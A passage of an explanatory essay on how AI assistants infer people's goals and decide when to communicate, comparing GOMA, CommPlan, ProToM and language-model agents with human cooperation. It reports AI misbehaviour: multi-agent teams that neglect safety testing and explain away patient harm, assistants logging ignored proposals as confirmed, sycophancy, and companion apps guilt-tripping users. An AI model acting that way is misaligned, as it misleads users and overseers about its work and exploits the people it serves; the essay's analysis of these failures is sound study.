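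The second test used VirtualHome, a household simulator, with tasks such as setting the table and loading the dishwasher. Neither partner could see inside closed containers or into every room. Over 25 scenarios with a simulated person, GOMA needed 20.1 steps on average, a speed-up of 55.8%.

GOMA outperformed two other assistants that talked. One ignored the person's goal and mentioned random objects she didn't know about. The other, CoELA, was built on a language model and sent about three messages per task, mostly about its own search. When the person asked for help finding a fork, for instance, it would later report "I found fork 323 in cabinet 132" but not mention things she still needed. CoELA dates from 2023, so we can infer little from this comparison about how GOMA would fare against the language models of 2026.

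Twelve people then tried the assistants through an online interface. Each completed one trial alone and one with each of four assistants. GOMA again sped them up the most, and they rated it highest for being helpful, communicating usefully and understanding their goal. CoELA inferred goals in the same way as GOMA, but participants thought only GOMA understood theirs, presumably because it mentioned things they needed.

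The ranking is tentative because each assistant had only 12 trials. But the participants' behavior showed that a useless message can reduce the value of later ones, which the simulation had missed. With the simulated person, the assistant that mentioned random objects did slightly better than a silent one because it occasionally said something useful. With real people it did no better, because they stopped paying attention to it. GOMA doesn't account for this effect, since it applies the same fixed penalty to every message.

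### Where the score goes wrong

GOMA rewards any change of plan, whether or not it is an improvement. Ying and colleagues chose this measure because it is hard to estimate directly how a remark will affect the whole task. The measure works well when a person has no idea where to look, but can go wrong in other situations. The table gives examples with invented numbers and a cost of 0.5.

| What the robot could tell Ana | Her plan before | Her plan after | Divergence | Robot's choice |
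|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the plates are, when she has no idea | 0.25 for each of four places | 0.97 for one, 0.01 for the others | 1.22 | Speaks |
| That there are also plates elsewhere, no nearer than the ones she is about to fetch | 0.97 for one, 0.01 for the others | 0.49 for each of two, 0.01 for the others | 1.57 | Speaks |
| That the plates aren't where she is sure they are | 0.97 for one, 0.01 for the others | 0.97 for a different one, 0.01 for the others | 4.39 | Speaks |
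| That a pan is hot | 0.20 for touching it | 0.01 for touching it | 0.18 | Stays silent |

The remark about the second set of plates doesn't help Ana, yet it scores higher than telling her where to find plates when she has no idea where they are. The warning about the pan could prevent a burn, but it scores too low because she probably wouldn't have touched the pan. A score based on what the receiver gains, like the one in the Wumpus game, would get both cases right.

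In the third case, the remark is very useful if the robot is right. If somebody has moved the plates since the robot last saw them, the remark sends Ana away from the right place, but the score is just as high because GOMA assumes that whatever the robot is nearly certain about is true. GOMA also doesn't treat Ana's confidence as evidence. It infers her goal from her actions, but it infers her beliefs about the home only from what she could have seen and what the robot has told her. If she walks straight to a cupboard, the robot doesn't conclude that she may know something about its contents.

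The robot also assumes that Ana hears, understands and believes it. It updates its model of her mind as soon as it has spoken, without waiting for an acknowledgement like Ben's "Got it", let alone evidence like the rattle of tent pegs. If it allowed for a 40% chance that she would miss the remark about the plates, the expected divergence would fall from 1.22 to 0.41, and the robot would stay silent. So the assumption can affect whether the robot speaks, as well as its model of what Ana knows afterwards.

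GOMA doesn't tell people what they already know, because that wouldn't change any of the plans it simulates. This avoids a lot of chatter, but it also means the assistant can't deliberately make a fact common knowledge, as the student did by saying aloud that Peter would be late.

Finally, the designers gave the assistant a list of possible goals in VirtualHome. If Ana is collecting plates to pack for a move and packing isn't on the list, the robot has to interpret this as a listed goal, such as setting the table or loading the dishwasher. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) distinguishes robots that know the person's goal but have to infer how she will pursue it from robots that receive no goal. It treats working without a given goal as the highest level of initiative. A fixed list makes this level much easier, because the robot only has to choose among goals somebody has already thought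 of.

Ying and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They had not tested GOMA on a physical robot. They want later versions to communicate about any information relevant to the task and to represent beliefs about more than the states of objects.

### Scoring the result instead of the change

An older system, CommPlan, also evaluated messages by their effect on the task. Unhelkar, Li and Shah tested it in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2020), using a robot arm that poured juice while a person made sandwiches in the same small kitchen. The two couldn't work at the same spot at the same time. The robot could say where it was going, ask where the person was going, or ask the person to make the next sandwich at a particular spot.

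CommPlan chooses words and movements together, looking for the combination that should earn the team the most reward after subtracting the cost of speaking. Unlike GOMA's, this cost depends on timing. In the experiment it was

cost = 15^(1 − t/3)

during the first three seconds after the robot's last message, where t is the number of seconds since that message. A second message would cost 15 immediately, about 6 after one second and about 2.5 after two. From three seconds on, the cost is 1.

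The robot also allows for the person not doing as it asks. It assumes a 0.9 probability that she answers a question and a 0.9 probability that the answer it picks up is correct. The researchers set these numbers by hand and used the same ones for everyone, although people differ in how willing they are to answer a robot.

Fifteen people worked with a robot using CommPlan, a silent robot, and a robot that followed hand-written rules about when to speak. The team reward was always negative because time spent on the task and collisions both lowered it.

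| How the robot communicated | Team reward | Time | Robot's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −292.2 | 95.4 s | 0 |
| By hand-written rules | −312.2 | 98.7 s | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236.4 | 88.4 s | 5.4 |

CommPlan earned a significantly better reward than the other two, but the differences in time were not significant (p = 0.11), and the participants didn't rate the robots differently. In *Teaching robots workplace etiquette*, an article from the researchers' laboratory, MIT CSAIL, Li compares many hand-written rules to a co-worker who "keeps bugging you on Slack". In this experiment, though, CommPlan spoke more often than the robot that used hand-written rules, so its advantage must have come from what it said and when.

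CommPlan avoids GOMA's main weakness, but it requires more information. Both partners can see everything physical that matters to the task, so only their intentions are hidden, and the robot never has to tell anyone where the plates are. Developers also have to specify the task, its rewards and how people respond to each kind of message. GOMA uses a rougher measure partly because it works in a home where neither partner can see everything.

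Later systems judge messages by their results even when the people involved can't see everything, but most of them give the assistant a full view. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic*, built a coach that watches a team and doesn't act itself. In one task, two partners have to carry three heavy boxes to a truck. Each box takes both of them, but they can see only their own surroundings and can't talk. From the way they move, the coach infers which box each is heading for. It then compares the score it expects with the score they could expect if they agreed on the best plan, and speaks only if

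expected score with the best shared plan − expected score now > cost + margin

For the boxes, the penalty for speaking was 1 and the margin was 5, so the coach spoke only if it expected to save the team more than about six time steps. It assumed people would follow its advice 90% of the time.

In a randomised trial, 60 people worked with a robot teammate, half of them with the coach and half without. In the box task, teams with the coach scored 90.8 on average, after the researchers deducted points for the interruptions, compared with 78.6 for teams without it. In a rescue task, they saved 6.1 of seven victims, compared with 5.3. The coach spoke only 3.9 times per box task and 2.3 times per rescue. This is better evidence than most studies of such assistants offer, but it doesn't show that the coach chose its moments well. The control group had no coach, and the coach could see things the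 players couldn't, so one that spoke less selectively might have helped too.

*ProToM* (Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which shares two designers with GOMA, addresses GOMA's weakness most directly. The program advises two people who have separate goals but could help each other, for instance because one can easily reach an ingredient the other needs. It infers both goals and estimates how many steps each possible piece of advice would save in total. It gives advice only if doing so would save enough steps and change the recipient's behaviour enough.

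In *Overcooked*, the assistant spoke only if the expected saving exceeded two steps. The remark about a second set of plates would fail this test. The warning about the hot pan would also fail, because a step count doesn't include burns, but the method would work with a measure of performance that did.

In simulations, ProToM was compared with language models that saw a picture of the game and chose from the same list of messages. In the *Overcooked* scenarios, its speed-up was 117%, compared with 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model most successful at getting both tasks finished. The language models often misjudged goals or the layout of the kitchen.

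Nine pairs of people then played with ProToM and with GPT-4o. They finished every game with ProToM and 66% with GPT-4o, which slowed them down. The two assistants sent similar numbers of messages, but people ignored five of ProToM's and ten of GPT-4o's. The researchers chose GPT-4o partly because o3, a stronger model, took about 49 seconds for each step of the game. Both models are now old, and ProToM had the advantage of a built-in planner and a list of possible goals. ProToM also assumes that people will follow its advice, which the participants didn't always do.

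### Assistants built on language models

A language model doesn't need a list of goals, and it can talk about almost anything. It may also be good at working out what someone wants. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 unclear instructions, such as a request for a key from somebody standing near a locked door. Given seven worked examples, the models were about as good at inferring the person's goal and planning what to do as 52 human participants, who had only general instructions and two sample problems. But the models were responding to a request, so they didn't have to decide whether to speak up.

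That decision seems to be harder for them. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) describes agents that receive each other's messages piece by piece and can interrupt at any point. When the researchers only prompted a model to decide, it tended to be overconfident and interrupt before it had enough information. Interrupting early saved time in that round but often led to more rounds or worse results.

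Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested eight models on customer service tasks such as exchanging an order, including the recent GPT-6-Astra. Simulated customers revealed their preferences only when asked. To measure the burden on the customer, the researchers charged between 1 and 3 units for each question:

cost of a question = 1 + difficulty of reading it + how avoidable it was

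The last two terms range from 0 to 1. A question is avoidable if, for example, the customer has already answered it or the assistant could look up the answer. Asking a customer to confirm her only order therefore carries a larger penalty than asking whether she would accept a replacement.

Two human annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the higher-cost conversation more tiring 75% of the time. Avoidable questions explained most of this, and question length hardly mattered. This is consistent with how people in VirtualHome tuned out an assistant that kept mentioning things they didn't need.

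The simplest remedy is to limit the number of questions. The gain from asking is how much better an assistant does with unlimited questions than with none.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the gain from asking that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

Limits looked better when measured by total reward because the assistants, which kept 86 to 94% of it, could earn much of it without asking anything. Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the demand on attention by only 16%.

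The researchers also tried a rule similar to GOMA's, under which the assistant asked a question only if it expected to learn enough to justify asking. The rule did not reduce the attention cost. Even under the same limit on questions, three GPT models chose less valuable questions with the rule than without it. This may be because GOMA calculates the effect of a message from explicit probabilities, whereas a language model has to estimate how much it would learn. Such estimates can be poor. For example, models in the puzzle task were almost as certain after the researchers added look-alike pieces as they were before.

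When the assistant checked each proposed question against a record of the customer's earlier answers and what it had already looked up, the demand on attention fell by another 13% under the same limit, with little loss of reward. Reviewing questions without this record made the choice of questions worse.

The models differed greatly in how useful their questions were. When they could ask freely in the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. So the newest models can be far more selective than the ones that GOMA and ProToM outperformed. However, the customers were simulated, and the results depended on how forthcoming they were. With one question allowed, checking questions against the record raised GPT-6-Astra's reward by 11.7 points when customers disclosed only what they were asked about, but lowered it by 2.5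 points when they followed the benchmarks' original instructions.

These assistants only ask questions, but other recent designs also let a language model offer help or information. *PASK* (2026) describes an assistant that tries to infer needs the user hasn't expressed. Its objective is the benefit of its help minus a weighted penalty for help that is unnecessary, badly timed or irrelevant. This is closer to CommPlan than to GOMA because it measures the value of the help rather than the change of plan. *ProACT* (2026) applies a similar idea to group conversations. Its agent should speak only if there is evidence that the collaboration is breaking down, and stay silent if the group is making progress or already resolving the problem itself.

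The assistant in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) asks for the user's agreement before it acts. While it watches, it can look things up but not change anything. If it sees an opportunity to help, it proposes an action, and it gets the tools to carry it out only after the user accepts. If it guesses the user's goal wrong, she gets an unwanted message instead of an unwanted action, though she still has to read and answer every proposal.

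## The argument from human cooperation to machine design

Most of the machines described so far rest on the same line of thought. People cooperate well because they align their minds, so machines that work with people should learn to do it too. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023), in *The SocialAI School*, argue that artificial agents meant to learn from people and join in their activities probably need the same core social skills as people. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

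1. People cooperate as well as they do because they communicate to align their minds.
2. The mechanism they use would still work without a human body and human motives.
3. Artificial agents face the same problem as people, because their partners know and want things they can't observe.
4. Building this mechanism into a machine, or training the machine to acquire it, works better than the alternatives.

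### How much do conventions do?

Much human cooperation involves no thought about anyone's mind. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, give the example of two strangers who meet at a job interview. They already know roughly how to behave from the setting, so they are partly coordinated before either speaks. Tomasello (2025), in *Shared Intentionality*, also gives conventions a large role. Strangers from the same cultural group coordinate by following them, and group members make sure that others do too.

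The same is true of some of the machines. In the kitchen game, sensible starting expectations about who should do what helped two cooks far more than learning from each other's behaviour did. The two agents that blocked each other in the middle of the grid would have gone round opposite sides if they had followed a rule to keep right, without needing theory of mind or a message.

But a convention helps only in the situations it covers, and people have to establish it first. The students in the tangram task had to talk at length before short names were enough. Tomasello would add that conventions also rest on common ground, since members of a group assume that everyone in the group knows them. That seems too strong for simple cases, because a driver can keep to one side of the road out of habit. The premise is most plausible for new or ambiguous situations. In other situations, a designer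 should first check whether a fixed rule would be enough.

### Does the mechanism need a living body?

*Agency and Intentionality* (Tomasello, 2025) describes agents in terms an engineer could use, as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor how well the action is going. Tomasello's *The Evolution of Agency* distinguishes four kinds of agent in human ancestry: goal-directed early vertebrates, intentional early mammals, rational early apes, and early humans, who could also act as a shared agent.

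Tomasello's *Agency and Cognitive Development* describes a similar sequence in children. Infants under nine months represent only what is actually the case. Toddlers also represent what is possible, and children over three also represent what ought to be.

Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, suggests that builders of human-like AI could benefit from studying how agency evolved. In his account, it evolved through increasingly complex architectures, and shared agency coordinated through language came last. Language models have developed in nearly the opposite order. They learned from human language first, and developers then gave them goals, tools and ways to check their work. If each kind of agency depends on the earlier ones, such a system may talk like a partner but lack the underlying organisation that makes someone a partner. But the order may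 not matter for machines, because evolution had to build on existing animals and engineers don't.

Birhane and McGann have a more basic objection. They take an enactive view, on which minds arise from what living bodies do to keep themselves going. In their view, language is something people do together, and text is only a partial trace of it. They argue that language models lack three things this activity requires:

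- Embodiment. When words fail, two people can fall back on what they both see and feel to work out what they mean. A model has no such experience to share.
- Participation. An utterance is incomplete until somebody responds to it, and the response changes what the two are doing. A model's training text is fixed.
- Precariousness. A living thing has to keep acting or it will fall apart, and people can also lose their standing with others. A conversation therefore has stakes for them that it doesn't have for a model.

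Birhane and McGann compare talking to a language model with playing a video game that creates new landscape wherever the player walks. The landscape blurs when the player looks closely, and it may have changed when the player returns. Their example is a ChatGPT conversation from April 2023, in which the program answered each prompt without keeping track of the discussion. They conclude that a model is no more a collaborator to its user than clay is to a sculptor.

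They also argue that the simplest real case of language looks more like an adult playing with an infant who can't talk yet than like text, and they reject the idea that engineers can start with text and add a body later. This agrees with the research on pointing, in which one-year-olds communicate before they can say a sentence.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They argue that a language model isn't the product of its own activity, doesn't generate its own goals, and is only partly the source of its interactions with its surroundings. They call it a "library-that-talks", but say that it changes what people can do.

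A designer can accept that a machine and a person work differently and still ask whether the machine does the job. Birhane and McGann say that we learn as little about human language from a language model as we do about a hummingbird's flight from an Airbus, but an Airbus still flies. Similarly, GOMA could tell Ana where the plates were without ever being hungry. *Interrogating artificial agency* makes the related point that primitive actions may not require reasons or a mind, so artificial systems might act without either.

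The long-running agents of 2026 also differ from the chatbot that Birhane and McGann tested. An agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message gets feedback from something other than text about the world. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, observe that current agents form and evaluate plans and sub-goals, but that people still set most of the agents' final goals. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) goes further and describes agents that revise their own goals. But the paper is theoretical, and revising a goal within a task someone else has set is much easier than having goals of one's own.

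These agents fit Tomasello's description of a feedback control system fairly well. They only partly meet the demand for participation. They can carry a task forward over many steps, but the personal assistants tested for memory recorded proposals as confirmed when users had ignored them. They don't meet the demand for precariousness at all. *The Embodied Hijack* points out that such systems don't maintain themselves, and that nothing in their operation is organised around staying in existence.

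The body matters to cooperation mainly as a source of motive. According to the interdependence hypothesis, early humans helped their partners and kept their commitments because they would otherwise go hungry. A machine needs a substitute motive, such as the shared reward in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and how good a partner it is will depend on that substitute. Giving it a need to survive would be a strange solution, because its interests could then conflict with its user's. Designers can probably copy human inference without copying the body, but they can't assume that the willingness to help will come with it.

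### Do machines face the same problem?

People have to communicate because they can't read each other's minds, whereas one program can send another an exact copy of everything it has stored. This looks like a strong objection to modelling teams made up only of machines on human cooperation.

Developers often keep agents' information separate. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose members share neither their reasoning nor their chat histories, so anything one agent learns from another has to come through a message or a shared file. Pooling everything was possible, but each of the nine agents would then have had to read what all nine had done.

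Copying also solves only part of the problem. Suppose the two library guards are identical programs with identical information about the spilled coffee, and exactly one of them should report it. They will reason in the same way, so both will go or both will stay unless they have a message or a rule to tell them apart. Openness, however, should be easier for machines than for people, because a log that every agent has to read can work like the loudspeaker in the hot dog experiment.

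A person and a machine can't copy each other's memories, so their communication is closer to human conversation. But people may not treat a machine as they would a human partner. In *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, Corti and Gillespie (2016) had people talk with a chatbot whose replies either appeared on a screen or were repeated aloud by a person. Corti, in *Developing the cyranoid method*, calls this combination of a program's words and a human body an "echoborg". Only some participants knew that a program produced the words. People were less likely to start repairing a misunderstanding when the replies appeared on a screen, and also when they knew the words came from a program.

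If people don't bother to correct a machine, a design that relies on their corrections will work worse than evidence from human cooperation suggests. LSE's article about the study concludes that better technology won't be enough, and that people will also have to expect more of machines and make more effort.

In logs of real conversations with language models, users repaired misunderstandings far more often than when a person played the assistant. This is compatible with Corti and Gillespie's finding, although it seems to show the opposite. They used the same chatbot throughout, so their result concerns how willing people are to repair misunderstandings, while the number of repairs in the logs also depends on how often the model misunderstands. Users from 2023 onwards may also be more willing than the 2016 participants, because they want something from the assistant and have learned that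 correcting it can work.

Machines also need not be limited to what people can do. Gweon and colleagues recommend human communication as a starting point because it is the best-known case of two complex systems exchanging so much information, but they acknowledge that it is far from perfect and may not always be the best model for making machines intelligible. In the puzzle experiment, the clearest shared names were identification numbers, which no pair of people had needed for tangram figures. A machine could also keep its view of the task permanently on display, which people can't do with their thoughts.

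### Building the skills in, or training at scale

The SocialAI School turns experiments from developmental psychology into environments for artificial agents. The agent shares a small grid world with a scripted character. The designers can vary what this character knows, how it communicates and how much it helps. The environments draw on Tomasello's work on joint attention, pointing and imitation, and on the psychologist Jerome Bruner's idea that children learn to communicate in routine exchanges in which an adult gradually helps less and demands more.

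Kovač and colleagues use it for several kinds of experiment:

- Whether an agent that has learned to use pointing in some situations can use it in new ones.
- Whether an agent that has practised one role in a joint task can take over its partner's.
- Whether gradually withdrawing help, as Bruner's adults do, makes learning easier.

The test with new situations is the most useful for this argument, because an agent might learn to open whichever box the other character points at and still respond incorrectly when the character points at a lever. Its training score wouldn't show this. Similarly, the infants could have found the hidden toys by simply following a finger, and this explanation was ruled out only when they also responded to what they and the adult had been doing.

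The school also has limits, which its designers partly acknowledge by presenting it as a tool and a first step, not as a benchmark or a recipe for a socially competent agent. A scripted partner can't be confused or offended, or change its mind about the task, unless someone has written that into the script. Kovač and colleagues think an agent probably needs very different methods, such as purpose-built architectures, to deal with other agents than to handle objects. Building the environments doesn't test that claim. To test it, somebody would have to train a purpose-built agent and a general one on the same experience and see which copes better with new partners.

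The case for general training is that it has often worked better than human design. Chai and Railton cite AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. According to its developers, it played better as they removed more human input. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* adds that richer and larger-scale experience tends to improve what a system learns and how well this transfers to new cases. It also warns that the solution to one narrow task may be quite different from one that handles many tasks well. If so, we may learn little about what a general assistant needs from a module that works in a three-by-three grid.

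Others doubt that scale is the right route. MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI* reports a conversation with the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum about machines that would start with simple abilities and build on them, as babies do. Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025) argue that infants can learn social skills only because they act on their own goals in a social world. Their argument is a reason to doubt learning passively from text, but a weaker objection to training an agent through its own actions, which developers can also do at scale.

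AlphaZero is also a poor guide here because it trained by playing against copies of itself. That works for chess, but a copy of an assistant is not a good stand-in for a person. Two copies might learn to use a blue button to mean "fetch the red object" and get a perfect score, even though nobody else would understand the signal. Training for cooperation needs people or realistic simulations of them, and both are harder to obtain than games of chess.

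The results so far don't completely favour either explicit structure or general training. Hand-built models of minds outperformed language models at giving timely advice, but those language models are now old, and GPT-6-Astra has since gained a lot from very few questions. A fixed theory of teaching didn't help a robot learn from real teachers. The clearest recent gain came from combining a language model with a separate list of what the user had accepted. General training seems to be the better source of broad knowledge about people, while explicit structure helps a system keep track of particular facts. This conclusion is tentative because nobody has compared the two approaches across the whole range of cooperative tasks with models of equal strength.

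### Why a group chat didn't make teams safer

If AI teams mainly lacked a way to align their minds by communicating, letting them talk should help. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this with teams of Claude models that shared the goal of making the same project succeed.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. These goals conflicted because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis. Even a program that treated nobody without sepsis would have had to treat 27 patients to reach 95%, at an average cost of $1,445 across all 100. The researchers scored safety as the share of sepsis cases that the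 finished program caught.

An ordinary team had one manager, who divided the work among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for a program built by a single agent. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models but only about 1 and 5 points for the remaining two.

The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the estimated gain over an ordinary team, averaged across models. The last column shows the share of that gain that disappears after accounting for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed that it was harming patients and tried to fix it.

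| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught (percentage points) | Share linked to testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a shared safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The manager made one of the programmers the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change anyone's code. Having a safety lead worked on most models but unevenly on two. Only combining the lead with the document reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible did not, and neither did having agents review each other's work.

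Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own part of the program, so often nobody tested the whole program, and those who saw a problem sometimes explained it away or left it to someone else. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people in groups do this too, which suggests that agents modelled on human teamwork can also reproduce its faults.

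The explanation is well supported for the sepsis task but less so elsewhere. Another Claude model labelled the behaviour in the transcripts. It had to quote evidence for each label, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced the labels. In a second task, building a news recommender, the gaps were smaller, from 3 to 17 points, and the group chat was again unreliable. The agents' behaviour in that task consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Combining the lead and the document closed the gap for every model except one, for which it closed only part of the gap. All the models came from one company.

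The safety document gave every programmer the same account of what the system should do, yet it hardly changed how often they tested it or noticed harm, so a lack of shared information was not the teams' main problem. The document seems to have made them more cautious only within their own parts. A safety lead gives one agent a role and the authority to act, which is closer to an institution than to a shared mental state. This supports the objection that conventions and institutions account for much of human cooperation. It also fits Gilbert's view that acting together involves obligations to each other as well as knowledge of what the others think. A designer who copies only the communication from human teams may leave out the roles and obligations that get somebody to act.

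### When aligned minds are not a good thing

A machine that aligned minds perfectly might still do harm, because people can agree on something false. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that five AI assistants showed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They also found that people, and programs trained to predict their preferences, sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, so training on preferences can encourage sycophancy.

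Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with such agreement. Suppose Ana is 70% sure that the tent is in the green bag, and a friend who is right 80% of the time independently says that it is. Her confidence should rise to

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.90

An assistant that always agrees with her would have agreed wherever the tent was, so she should stay 70% sure. If she mistakes it for an independent judge, she becomes 90% sure without having learned anything. (The numbers are invented.) By the definitions at the start, she and the assistant may appear to have matching beliefs and even an open agreement.

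This is a problem for any design that rewards agreement itself. If people communicate partly to confirm that others are like them, as Vasil and colleagues propose, a sycophantic assistant gives them the evidence they are looking for. A better design would reward beliefs that are accurate as well as shared. It would sometimes have to correct the user, for example by telling Ana that the tent is in the other bag.

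The ability to work out what someone thinks also helps anyone who wants to exploit that person. The guide in the Wumpus game chooses signals by their effect on what the hunter does. If a designer replaces the hunter's score with a shop's profit, the same calculation finds the most effective sales pitch. An assistant that detects a user's loneliness could suggest that she call a friend, or it could use her loneliness to keep her talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes companion apps that respond to a user's goodbye by making her feel guilty or afraid of missing something. Better theory of mind would make such messages more effective, so protection from them has to come from the system's goals and from rules about what its developers may do.

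The best-known advocates of cooperative AI accept much of this. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that researchers should study how machines can help agents of all kinds cooperate, including people with other people. They name four requirements: understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments they can believe, and building institutions. Their list is broader than the argument from aligned minds, and the experiments with safety leads suggest that this breadth is needed.

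They also warn that cooperation can harm outsiders, as when companies collude to keep prices high, and that the skills it requires can make an agent better at deception and threats. Cooperation may even depend on coercion, for instance when a group punishes cheats. They still think the research is worthwhile, because problems from traffic to pandemics are partly failures to cooperate. For them, cooperation means finding ways to make everyone involved better off. By that standard, an assistant that flatters Ana into packing the wrong bag has failed, however closely their beliefs match. Two pricing programs that understand each other perfectly may benefit their owners but not the customers, so a designer has to decide whether customers count among those involved.
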